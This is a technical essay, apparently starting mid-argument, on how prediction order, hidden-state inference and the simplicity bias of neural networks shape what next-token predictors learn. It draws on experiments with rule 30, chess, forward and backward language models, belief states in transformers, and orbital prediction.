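4. The average log loss is at least −log₂ of the average probability, so X costs more than c log₂ n bits given Y.

If fast algorithms could invert f only once in a billion attempts, putting Y first would take about 30 extra bits. The guaranteed gap is small because the definition of a one-way function rules out only success rates above one over some power of n. If nobody could invert f better than by guessing, the gap would be close to n bits.

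A model that predicts in both directions gives P(X), P(Y | X), P(Y) and P(X | Y), and Bayes' theorem requires that P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y). Finzi and colleagues show, as a corollary, that if a fast model fits the forward direction to within a fixed number of bits, then for some x the left side exceeds the right by a factor that grows faster than any power of n. The model then defines two incompatible distributions over the same pairs, so there is no single answer to which hypothesis it represents.

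### Rule 30 and chess in both directions

Rule 30 updates a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's new value is the XOR of its left neighbour with the OR of the cell itself and its right neighbour. Finzi and colleagues applied this rule eight times to rings of different sizes. They trained some transformers to predict the final row from the first, and others to predict the first row from the final one. The forward models reached the lowest possible loss, but the backward models stayed above it.

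Eight updates are few enough for a transformer to compute. Finzi and colleagues checked this by writing one update in a programming language restricted to operations that transformers can perform. In the earlier experiment, which used 48 updates, their networks failed on rule 30 even in the forward direction. Researchers believe that rule 30 is hard to invert, but nobody has proved it. The experiment with eight updates does not show whether no fast program can invert the function or these networks just failed to learn how.

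Chess is a less artificial example. Finzi and colleagues took games from the website Lichess and wrote each one in two formats, one with the moves before the final board and one with the moves after it. In the first format, a model that has read the moves can work out the board by applying the rules. In the second, it has to predict the board before seeing any moves, then find moves that lead to it.

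They trained models with between 1 million and 160 million parameters on 5 billion characters in each format. To estimate epiplexity, they trained a second network on samples from each model and counted the bits needed to specify those samples to someone who already had the second network. With enough computation, the board-first format had both higher loss and higher epiplexity, meaning that more of the text remained unpredictable but the models also learned more structure. With little computation, the difference disappeared, probably because the models had learned only surface patterns common to both formats.

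The extra structure partly carried over to other tasks. After further training on 50,000 examples, models from the two formats were equally accurate on difficult chess puzzles. But the board-first model was significantly more accurate at sorting positions into nine classes according to which side was ahead and by how much. Finzi and colleagues attribute this to a richer representation of the board. Some of the advantage might simply come from a familiar format, since each example in the sorting task begins with a board, as in the board-first training data, while the puzzles consist of moves.

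In the chess experiment, the order that was harder to predict also led the models to learn a longer description of the data. This need not happen in general. For example, putting the outputs of a one-way permutation before their inputs may raise a fast learner's loss without leading it to learn a longer description.

### Forward and backward language models

Ordinary text is also slightly easier to predict forwards than backwards. In 1951, Claude Shannon had people guess the letters of English text in both directions. Guessing backwards felt much harder, but the scores were only slightly worse. Papadopoulos and colleagues repeated the comparison with pairs of language models that differed only in whether they were trained to predict text forwards or backwards. The table shows how much higher the backward model's loss was.

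| Parameters | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | −0.33% | +0.15% |
| 22 million | +0.11% | +1.49% |
| 162 million | +0.49% | +2.07% |
| 405 million | +0.76% | +2.65% |

For the largest models in the table, the difference is about 8 bits over a 256-token passage in English and 27 bits in French. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) The gap also grew as the context increased from 16 to 512 tokens. In six other languages, the forward model also did better at both sizes tested. Older types of recurrent network showed the same pattern once they were large enough.

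These models use a tokenizer fitted to forward text, which might have given the forward models an advantage. Papadopoulos and colleagues checked this by fitting new tokenizers to reversed Greek and French, and the gap stayed almost the same.

One suggested explanation for why prediction order matters does not depend on cryptography. For example, a sequence might consist of two strings of bits, x and y, where y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₁ XOR x₂, y₃ = x₂ XOR x₃ and y₄ = x₃ XOR x₄. Each bit of y depends on at most two bits of x, but computing x₄ from y alone requires all four bits of y. When each output of a rule depends on only a few inputs, the outputs of the reverse rule usually depend on many. Rules with many dependencies were harder for networks to learn.

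In another test, forward and backward networks first mastered a rule of this type for 20-bit strings, then trained for 400 steps on a slightly altered version. With two changes to the forward rule, the forward network's loss was 0.347 and the backward network's was 0.353. With six changes, the losses were 0.367 and 0.387. Papadopoulos and colleagues propose that people can teach one another only small changes to a language, and that a change that is small for speakers who predict forwards tends to be large for speakers who predict backwards. Over time, this would favour languages that are easier to predict forwards.

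The proposal is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from artificial data and involves a weaker kind of complexity than the primes do. A short program can quickly reverse any of these XOR rules by solving a system of linear equations, so the backward rule is simple by the standard of short, fast programs and is harder only for networks trained on examples.

In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier comparisons had methodological flaws. Some omitted the start-of-sequence marker, so the two directions left out different factors of the joint probability. Others refitted the tokenizer to reversed text, which changes the tokens. Luo and Xu's team criticize Papadopoulos and colleagues for refitting, but acknowledge that it had little effect in that study.

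To avoid these problems, Luo and colleagues trained 27 models on neuroscience papers, using three sizes, three orders (forward, backward and scrambled) and three random initializations for each combination. The forward models again had slightly lower losses than the backward ones, and the gap widened with size. The scrambled models, which used one fixed permutation of the positions in each passage, had much higher losses. In the forward and backward models, attention was strongest for tokens that were very near or as far away as possible, but the scrambled models did not show this pattern.

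The scrambled order has low Kolmogorov complexity. The GPT-2-type models process up to 1,024 tokens at a time, and about 8,800 bits can specify any permutation of 1,024 positions. With unlimited computation, a predictor for the scrambled order would therefore be little more than a kilobyte longer than one for the forward order. The losses reflect both the networks' bias toward certain positions and the real difficulty of predicting a word when the words around it are still missing, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

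Not every study finds a preferred direction. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) points out that the training objective has none, and cites work in which models trained from scratch on reversed text matched the learning curves of models trained on forward text. A difference of less than 1% would be easy to miss in such a comparison. The same paper discusses the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" may fail to answer questions that require "B is A", so learning to predict in one direction does not automatically enable a model to predict in the other.

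### Models that can choose their order

If a sequence is hard to predict in one order, a hypothesis could specify another. An instruction to read backwards adds only a few bits to the description, and it makes a product followed by its prime factors easy to generate and evaluate. But it doesn't help someone who sees the product first and needs to predict the factors, because a backward predictor needs the end of the sequence before it can predict the beginning.

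A learner could instead prepare to write a sequence in any order. A masked diffusion model does this by learning to fill in any set of hidden tokens from the visible ones. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025) examines how much more the model has to learn as a result. For a sequence of ten tokens, a left-to-right model learns ten kinds of prediction, while a masked model learns 5,120, one for each token in each possible set of hidden tokens.

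Many of these predictions may be infeasible even when the source is simple. In one example from Kim and colleagues, each of N tokens receives a random colour, and further tokens record whether two of the colours differ. Predicting these records is trivial if the colours come first. If the colours and most of the records are hidden, the model has to find a colouring that fits the visible records, which resembles the well-studied problem of graph colouring. Assuming an unproved conjecture from statistical physics, Kim and colleagues prove that for a family of sources like this one, when the share of hidden tokens is within a certain range, no polynomial-time algorithm can recover the hidden values in a substantial fraction of cases, even given an exact description of the source. Unlike the example with primes, this result applies to randomly chosen sets of hidden tokens, the kind used to train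 masked models.

On ordinary text, Kim and colleagues found that a masked model's loss rose from 3.171 for left-to-right prediction to 3.212 for orders close to left-to-right and 3.245 for random orders. When generating, the model can avoid some of the hard predictions by choosing the order. In a Sudoku puzzle, the clues determine every empty cell, so the ideal loss is zero in any order. But some cells follow immediately from the clues, while others require a long search unless their neighbours are filled in first. A masked model that filled in cells in random order solved fewer than 7% of puzzles. When it used its own probabilities to choose the next cell, it solved almost 90% without further training. It also beat left-to-right models that had seven times as many parameters and had explicitly learned a good order.

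An insertion model can add a new token anywhere in the text it has written. Arnon and colleagues point out that it can write two primes and then insert their product in front of them. The same method works for the strings described earlier, f(x) followed by x, where f is any one-way function.

The output of a pseudorandom generator is hard to sample symbol by symbol in every fixed order, so reordering alone does not help. But assuming that one-way functions exist, Arnon and colleagues construct a pseudorandom generator whose output an insertion model can sample without hidden memory. The construction relies on choosing the insertion positions at random. Under a stronger assumption about one-way functions, they also find a distribution that an ordinary fast program can sample but a fast insertion model without hidden memory cannot. The number of bits per token in this distribution grows with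 the length of the sequence, and it is not known whether the result needs such large tokens.

These results are about sampling, and computing probabilities may still be difficult because an insertion model can produce the same text through many different sequences of insertions. The probability of the text is the sum of the probabilities of all these sequences. Free choice of order can therefore make a hypothesis easy to sample from without providing a fast way to compute the probability of a text or predict the next symbol.

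### Causes before effects

Order can also matter without a time limit if the factors of a distribution have separate descriptions. Papadopoulos and colleagues mention structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of the earlier variables and independent noise. One can write a distribution this way in any order, but the functions and noise may be simple in only some orders.

Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf used Kolmogorov complexity to make this idea precise in 2010. They assume that the distribution of a cause C and the mechanism that turns it into an effect E are independent, in the sense that knowing the shortest description of one does not help to shorten the description of the other. If so, then up to a constant,

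K(P(C)) + K(P(E | C)) = K(P(C, E)) ≤ K(P(E)) + K(P(C | E)).

The equality expresses the assumption, but the inequality holds without any assumption because P(E) and P(C | E) together determine the joint distribution. Describing the cause first therefore never makes the description longer, apart from the constant.

Suppose C is 1 with probability 0.3, and E copies C except for a random error with probability 0.1. The cause-first description needs only these two numbers. The effect-first description needs three: E is 1 with probability 0.34, and C is 1 with probability about 0.79 if E is 1 and about 0.045 if E is 0. The last two numbers determine both 0.3 and 0.1, so 0.34 is redundant, but someone who describes the factors separately still has to include it.

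The independence of cause and mechanism is an assumption about how the world produces distributions, and it can be false. For example, an engineer who tunes a device to its expected inputs makes the mechanism depend on the cause. If the probability that C is 1 always equaled the error rate, the cause-first description would contain the same number twice and might have no advantage over the effect-first one.

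One program that handles both steps can store 0.3 and 0.1 once and calculate the effect-first probabilities with Bayes' theorem, so it is only a fixed number of bits longer than its cause-first counterpart. The extra length arises when the steps are described separately, because separate descriptions cannot share their contents. The excess in online complexity, which swapping the bits in each pair can remove, arises for the same reason. Here the extra length also stays the same however many samples arrive, since the cause-first and effect-first descriptions give each sample the same probability. It therefore matters mainly while data are scarce, as the length of a wrapper does.

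## What a next-token predictor must learn about the process behind its data

A predictor can always work by running a copy of the generator, as the wrapper does, but this does not show that every good predictor contains one. Several well-known claims about language models depend on whether a good predictor must contain such a copy: that the models simulate whatever produced their training text, that they face a harder task than the people who wrote it, and that training merely matches a distribution. Sources with a few hidden states are a good place to start, because we can work out exactly what it takes to predict them.

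### Two hidden states and infinitely many belief states

Consider a source that writes one bit per step and has two hidden states, A and B. In state A it writes a 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In state B it either writes a 1 and stays, or writes a 0 and returns to A, again with equal probability. An observer who sees a 0 knows that the source is now in A, but a 1 could have come from either state.

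A belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal predictor assigns to the hidden states after seeing a prefix. After a 0 followed by n ones, we can find it by adding up the probabilities of the hidden paths that could have produced those ones.

1. The source is still in A only if it stayed there n times in a row, which has probability 2^(−n).
2. It is in B if it moved there at one of the n steps and has stayed since. Each of these n paths also has probability 2^(−n), so together they have probability n·2^(−n).
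3. The total is (n + 1)·2^(−n), so the probability of being in B is n/(n + 1).
4. Only B can write a 0, and it does so half the time. The next symbol is therefore 0 with probability n/(2n + 2).

For n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, this gives 0, 1/4, 1/3 and 3/8, and the values keep rising towards 1/2. No two are equal, so an exact predictor has to distinguish infinitely many belief states. But its program is short. It counts the number n of 1s since the last 0 and returns n/(2n + 2). If the two hidden states are equally likely at the start, the count begins at 1 instead of 0.

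| Measure | Generator | Exact predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 2 | Infinitely many |
| Entropy of the state | 1 bit | About 2.71 bits |
| Program | A few short instructions | A few short instructions |

The entropy is finite because long runs of 1s are rare. The long-run probability that the count equals n is (n + 1)/2^(n+2). A predictor that stops counting at ten needs only eleven states and does almost as well, because fewer than 1% of runs are longer than ten, and during those runs its predicted probability is off by less than 0.05.

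This source is a hidden Markov model, so the next symbol and the next hidden state depend only on the current hidden state. For each symbol x, a table T(x) lists the probabilities of writing x while moving from each hidden state to each possible next state. If the row of probabilities η is the current belief about the hidden state, the new belief after x is ηT(x) divided by the sum of its entries. This rule is the same for every hidden Markov model, so a predictor can consist of the generator's tables plus a fixed number of bits for the rule. With m hidden states, an update takes about m² multiplications, which is fast if m is small. For a pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed in its hidden state, the same short rule would have to update at least 2^128 entries.

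### Smallest predictors and smallest generators

Computational mechanics is a theory of the structure that optimal prediction requires. It groups pasts that lead to the same probabilities for all possible futures, and calls these groups causal states. In the two-state source, the causal states after the first 0 are the values of the count n. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2001) proves that causal states are minimal sufficient statistics, which means that they keep everything in the past that helps with prediction and that one can compute them from the states of any equally good predictor. Their entropy is a common measure of how much memory prediction requires. This entropy can be infinite if there are infinitely many causal states. When it is, *Ambiguity Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2021) measures how fast it diverges.

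A generator's states can have less entropy than a predictor's. *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) compares the two for sources in which each bit depends only on the bit before it. For example, suppose each bit differs from the last with probability 0.45. A predictor has to remember the last bit, which takes one bit of memory, although the past contains only about 0.007 bits of information about the future.

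Wolfgang Löhr had already found a three-state generator whose state has a lower entropy, about 0.57 bits. It tosses a fair coin for 90% of the symbols and repeats the previous symbol for the rest. Ruebeck and colleagues found the two-state generator that has the lowest possible entropy. Its first state always writes 0, and its second writes 1 with probability 0.55. After a 1, the generator goes to the second state. After a 0, it goes to the second state with probability 9/11 and otherwise to the first. It spends about 91% of its time in the second state, so the entropy is only about 0.44 bits.

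This saves average memory across many copies of the source. A single machine with two states still needs one physical bit to store its state. The ranking also depends on the measure, since Löhr's generator has more states than the predictor but less entropy. The generators and the predictor differ in program length by a few instructions at most. The result that prediction needs more memory than generation therefore does not imply that a simplicity prior based on program length would treat the two very differently.

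These generators all produce exactly the same distribution, so no amount of data could show which one is running. A predictor therefore can't be required to learn the actual mechanism behind its data. An exact predictor does have to distinguish any two pasts that lead to different distributions over future tokens.

Approximate prediction needs much less memory than exact prediction. In *Recursive memory for prediction and generation*, Feng and Meng (2026) consider a known hidden Markov source in which any hidden state can follow any other. A machine that rounds its probabilities for the hidden states after each symbol can still estimate the probability of any future event, however distant, to within a relative error of about ε. The number of bits it needs is proportional to log(1/ε), because new observations gradually reduce the effect of old rounding errors.

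Such a machine can need more memory to generate text. If its state depends only on the symbols it has written, small errors in each next-symbol distribution add up. For typical sources with two hidden states, Feng and Meng show that keeping the total error over T symbols below ε requires memory proportional to log(T/ε) bits. The dependence on T disappears if the machine samples a hidden state from its belief distribution and then runs the original source from there. It also disappears if the permitted error is a fixed amount per symbol, which is how people usually compare language models.

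A short rule may also need a lot of working memory. In Feng and Meng's example, each bit is a noisy copy of the bit n places earlier. The number of 1s among the last n bits can be written in about log₂ n bits, but keeping that count accurate as new bits arrive takes on the order of n bits, because the machine must store each bit until it drops out of the window.

### Belief states in transformers

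Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether trained networks contain belief states. They trained small transformers on hidden Markov sources and examined the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. One source, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief consists of three probabilities and can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. The possible beliefs form a fractal. A linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the three probabilities reproduced this fractal. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs and fitted the map again, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone does not explain the pattern.

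In Mess3, the belief is a linear function of the next-token probabilities, so a network that represented only those probabilities would look the same as one that represented the belief. In other sources, different beliefs can give the same next-token probabilities. For example, a source might repeat 0, 1 and a random bit forever. An observer who has seen only 01 knows that the random bit comes next. An observer who has seen only 10 knows that the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both should predict 0 and 1 with probability 1/2, but they should make different predictions about the symbols after that. A predictor that treated the two cases as the same would lose accuracy one or two steps later.

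Shai and colleagues ran this test with a source that repeatedly outputs two random bits followed by their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the true beliefs, with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit). The R² for distances between next-token probabilities was only 0.31. The beliefs were readable from all the layers together but not from any single layer.

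These networks were tiny, and the sources had only three to five hidden states. Shai and colleagues also did not show that the networks use the representations to update their probabilities for the hidden states. Other representations are possible, since a hand-built transformer solves the XOR task perfectly without a linear one.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for the same structure in six open language models without training them further. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters from a single hidden Markov source, and did this for 40 sources, 30 of them newly designed. The models had to infer both the kind of source and its current hidden state. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, a linear map recovered the belief states from the activations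 with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

Balcells and colleagues also changed the activations to replace the belief at the last ten positions with a different one. The models' predictions moved towards those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. For two of the families of sources, the next-token probabilities could not supply all the information about the belief that the activations contained.

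The R² values overstate how much the models had learned, because even text with only short-range patterns produced surprisingly high values. The models' predictions were also worse than their activations suggested. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as accurately as a simple model that looks at only the last three to five letters. It is also unclear whether the extra information about beliefs affects predictions beyond the next token. Still, the intervention results are good evidence that the models do more than match recent letters against earlier ones.

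All of this evidence comes from artificial sequences. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that showing a transformer tracks beliefs in a toy language does not show that it does so in a real one. A belief about everything that shaped a piece of ordinary text would also have far more entries than a residual stream has dimensions, so the network would have to compress it.

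Some of this compression may be lossless. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) considers two agents that react to each other's visible actions. If an observer's beliefs about the two agents' hidden states start out independent, they stay independent after every action. So for two agents with ten hidden states each, the observer can store two lists of ten probabilities instead of one list of a hundred. Transformers trained on such interactions developed separate linear representations of the two agents. Real authors share a language and a culture, so beliefs about them would rarely be fully independent.

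### Predicting from partly hidden inputs

In a small hidden Markov model, a predictor can reuse the generator's tables. In other cases it needs a procedure that the generator does not contain. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example of a murder mystery. To predict the culprit's name when the detective reveals it, a model has to work it out from the clues. As Finzi and colleagues point out, the novelist may have chosen the murderer first and written the clues to fit.

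Finzi and colleagues built experiments with the same structure. A source draws a random input, hides part of it, and shows the rest along with the result of a calculation on the whole input. The source only has to carry out the calculation, but a predictor also has to infer the hidden part from whatever it has seen of the result.

The first experiment applied four updates of rule 30, a cellular automaton that researchers believe is hard to invert, to an input row of 32 random cells. The source hid the first h cells of the input. The networks' total loss eventually approached h bits, the lowest possible with h random bits missing, but the training compute they needed grew exponentially with h. That growth would be expected if the networks learned to run all 2^h possible inputs through the rule and discard those that disagreed with the output so far. When h was small but above zero, the networks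 also learned a longer description of the data than when nothing was hidden.

In the second experiment, the source drew a random table of transition probabilities for eight symbols and used it to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. The network received the table without the entries for h of the symbols. It could look up the probabilities for the visible symbols, but its best strategy for the hidden ones was to count what had followed each symbol earlier in the sequence, which the source never does. The networks learned to use the visible entries first and to count later, and their final loss matched that of the two strategies combined. Epiplexity, the length of the learned model, was highest when the source hid only part of the table, because the networks then needed both strategies.

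Finzi and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that when computation is limited, there is no fixed bound on how much longer the best model can be than the generator. Without that limit, the wrapper provides such a bound.

A predictor may also need extra structure when it lacks the compute to run the generator forwards. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on repeated updates of another automaton, rule 54, which produces patterns that move and collide. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out the intermediate rows first. With little compute, the direct networks did better, and they learned longer and longer descriptions as compute increased. Finzi and colleagues think these networks were learning the types of moving pattern and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the description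 became much shorter, probably because they had learned to apply the rule itself.

Any model that learns by maximizing the probability of its data, autoregressive or not, has to infer hidden inputs, because evaluating the probability of an example requires weighing the hidden inputs that could have produced it. Finzi and colleagues mention variational autoencoders, which generate a whole example at once from hidden variables. They are trained with a second network that guesses the hidden variables from the example, but this network isn't needed to generate new examples after training.

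### Accurate orbits without Newton's laws

Even a very accurate predictor may not contain the laws behind its data in a form it can use for other tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as a simple function of the masses and the distance, but its predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas to fit the predicted forces found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's.

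The force in the force test is hard to infer from orbits because it is proportional to the planet's mass, which has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun. This can't be the whole explanation, though, since three of the five formulas didn't depend on distance at all.

Vafa and colleagues also used a more general test. They gave a pretrained model many small datasets in which the right answer depended only on the true state of the system, and checked whether it gave the same answer for inputs in the same state. In the board game Othello, where the state is the position on the board, a transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70 out of a perfect 1, while an untrained transformer scored 0.71. The trained model was also worse at giving different answers for different boards. When they trained a model to draw the board, it often drew the wrong one, but the wrong board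 frequently had the same legal moves as the true one.

These results and the evidence for belief states come from experiments that measure different things. A linear map can show that a network's activations contain information about the state. The test of Vafa and colleagues shows whether the network relies on that information when it learns a new task from a few examples. The results seem to conflict with the evidence for belief states because two boards with the same legal moves now can lead to different legal moves later, but a network could keep track of the board and still learn a new task more easily from other features.

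*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that details of the setup explain much of the failure on orbits. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated which bins were close together. The model only partly learned this spatial layout during training. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates, added noise to the inputs during training, and varied how many past positions the model could see. The table shows how well a linear map could recover two kinds of quantity from the activations.

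| Positions the model could see | R² for gravitational force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

A model given two past positions in an orbit seemed to calculate the force and take a small step, as Newton's laws suggest. A model given a hundred seemed to fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. The second model predicted more accurately because a long history averages out noise.

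Part of the result for force may follow from accurate prediction alone. A planet's acceleration is roughly its next position minus twice its current one plus its previous one, divided by the square of the time step. A model that has the last two positions and predicts the next one well therefore already contains most of the information the linear map uses. Liu and colleagues also did not repeat the test with new tasks, so it is unclear whether their two-position model would pass it.

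For a single planet and a fixed sun, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law predict the same orbits. Their predictions differ when the problem changes, for example if a second star appears. The training data contain no such cases, so the loss can't favour Newton's law. Which of the two a network learns depends on its inputs, its architecture and its training. The belief-state theory doesn't determine this either, because it identifies which pasts a perfect predictor has to distinguish, and many different calculations can make the same distinctions.

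### Simulators, predictors and distribution matching

The pseudonymous writer janus argued in September 2022 that a language model is best understood as a simulator. Scott Alexander explains in *janus simulators* that earlier writers on AI safety had expected agents that pursue goals, genies that follow orders or oracles that answer questions, and that janus thought language models were none of these. In janus's view, the model is more like the laws of physics than anything that obeys them. It can continue a text by a saint or a murderer without having that character's goals.

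The results of Balcells and colleagues fit this picture well. The same weights could follow forty different sources, and the prompt alone determined which one. But a model need not work the way the thing it simulates does, even though the word "simulator" suggests it. A program that writes bits by counting 1s and using n/(2n + 2) produces exactly the same distribution as the two-state source, yet it is never in state A or state B. Similarly, a model that writes a murder mystery one word at a time need not have chosen a murderer. It can keep several suspects possible until the text rules them out.

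The orbit experiments provide a stronger reason for caution about treating a model as a simulator. Unlike a simulation based on Newton's laws, a model that has learned to continue ellipses would not remain accurate when the conditions change. There are also processes that no fast next-token model can simulate from the visible text alone, such as those that depend on a secret seed. The evidence therefore supports the claim much better as a description of what models do with text similar to their training data than as an account of how they work inside.

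In 2023, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that language models are predictors rather than imitators, and that predicting what people write is harder than being one of the people who write it. Finzi and colleagues' experiments support his main point, since the networks had to learn to search or count to predict the output of a generator that did neither. Documents that give a number before its prime factors are a more extreme case, because the writer can start with the primes and multiply them, while the predictor has to factor the number. Human ability therefore doesn't limit what next-token training can reward.

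But a model may not learn to do a hard task, because training reduces the loss only through improvements that the model can find. In the rule 30 experiment, each extra hidden bit required much more computation, so a network with limited compute has to treat the result as partly random. For the output of a pseudorandom generator, the best feasible strategy is to treat every bit as a coin flip, which takes no skill. The pressure to exceed the author's abilities is therefore strongest when inference is difficult but feasible, as it was for the incomplete transition tables. Predicting a text can also be easier in some respects than writing it, because a predictor does not have to reproduce thinking that leaves no trace in the text.

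Likelihood training aims only to match the distribution of the data, since no model has a lower expected loss than the true distribution. But a model can learn something that was not in the process that generated its data, though people sometimes conclude otherwise. The networks learned the counting strategy, for example, from data whose generator did not contain it.

Matching a distribution is also a demanding goal. Cao and Vempala consider tests for distinguishing a model's text from real text, given a prefix and the next k tokens, such as a test that checks whether each step of a calculation is correct. They prove that if any test of a given size succeeds, it can be used to lower the model's loss by making the continuations it flags as generated less likely. If the rates at which the test flags real and generated text differ by ε on average, the loss falls by at least ε²/(4k) per token,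 which is 0.00025 nats for k = 10 and ε = 0.1.

If a slightly larger network can't reduce the loss by that much, no such test works. Training doesn't need to use the tests. The network's size grows only polynomially with k and does not depend on document length. However, the theorem assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss for its size, which no practical method guarantees. It also allows the running time to grow exponentially with k, which is enough time to factor a number by brute force.

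The theorem concerns only the text that a model produces. Two networks could pass every test of that text while one continues ellipses and the other calculates forces. Predicting which of them training will produce requires knowing which programs the network and its training method favour, as well as the target distribution.

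## What the simplicity bias of neural networks applies to

Experiments on small neural networks have found a strong bias towards simple functions. People often draw conclusions from this about language models, for example that they learn the simplest process that could have produced their training text, or that they end up with simple goals. Whether these conclusions follow depends on what "function" refers to.

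### Parameter settings and training runs

Each setting of a network's parameters makes it compute some function f. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call this correspondence the parameter-function map. Many settings can compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. There are two ways to measure how strongly a network favours f:

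- P(f) is the probability that the network computes f when its parameters are random, with the distribution that developers use to initialize it.
- P_SGD(f | S) is the probability that training on data S, from a random start, ends at f. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples.

If training picked a random setting from those that fit S, the second probability would equal P(f) divided by the total probability of all functions that fit. A network has a simplicity bias if these probabilities fall steeply as functions become more complex. Since −log₂ P(f) is a code length, we can also think of it as the description length of f in the network's own code.

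For an image classifier, f maps images to labels, whereas for an autoregressive network it maps every prefix to next-token probabilities. In the autoregressive case f is therefore a predictor, and the definition of the bias does not involve generators. If the bias carries over to language models, it favours predictors that are simple for a network with limited computation per token. Because f is also defined on prefixes that never occur in the data, the bias can affect how a model responds to inputs for which the training distribution implies nothing about the next token.

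The network uses the same weights at every position, which greatly changes P(f). Suppose that a fraction 2^(−20) of all weight settings make a network copy the symbol two places back. If each of 1,000 positions had its own network, the chance that they all copy would be 2^(−20,000). With shared weights, the chance is 2^(−20), because the rule has to arise only once. The network is therefore biased towards a simple rule for all prefixes, not towards a set of separately coded steps.

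Next-token probabilities are real numbers, so in practice one has to count the parameter settings that compute nearly the same function. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, did this for Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters. They estimate that a random setting has a chance of about 1 in 10^(360,000,000) of landing in the region around the trained weights where predictions diverge by less than 0.01 nats on average. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per parameter. Computers usually store a parameter in only 16 or 32 bits, so the figure is a poor estimate of how much the model has learned. The method tends to underestimate the size of the region, and it ignores equivalent settings elsewhere. It is more useful for comparisons, such as tracking the steady fall in the estimated probability as Pythia trained.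 The study measures a real next-token function, but it does not show that simpler next-token functions take up larger shares of the parameter settings.

### Evidence from small classifiers

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, about 3 × 10^38. They drew up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. A simple formula fitted the observed frequencies. It implies that the probabilities of the functions span 39 orders of magnitude and that about 1% of parameter settings produce the most common function.

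The common functions were all simple. To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote out a function's 128 outputs as a string and applied a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which exploits repeated patterns. They had expected this result from a general bound on maps of this kind,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b),

where K̃ is the estimated complexity, and a and b depend on the map. This is only an upper bound, so a simple function can still be rare. It also doesn't prove that a given network is biased.

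A network can generalize well for reasons other than simplicity bias, so Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They used a ten-layer network with the same seven inputs and weakened its simplicity bias by increasing the spread of the initial weights. They trained networks with the stronger and weaker bias on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set. The networks with the weaker bias made many more errors on simple targets, but both kinds did badly on very complex ones.

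Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But a slightly weaker bias can make a network much more likely to find a complicated function, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has probability 2^(−K), every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If each instead has probability 2^(−0.8K), the total grows as 2^(0.2K), so functions with complexity 100 are together about a thousand times as probable as functions with complexity 50.

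Mingard and colleagues found similar patterns on the image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a different measure of complexity. Citing earlier comparisons, they treat the share of parameter settings that produce a given function as roughly equal to the share of training runs that do. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found that this approximation can fail badly when data are scarce. For networks whose weights were all +1 or −1, they estimated the test accuracy of typical random settings that fit every training image. The table shows the results for handwritten digits and a network of about 76,000 parameters.

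| Training images | Random settings that fit | SGD | Gradient descent on all images at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

The gap narrowed with more data in most of the networks tested, but even with 600 images, training still did better than random selection. A function's share of parameter settings is therefore not always a good guide to how often training finds it.

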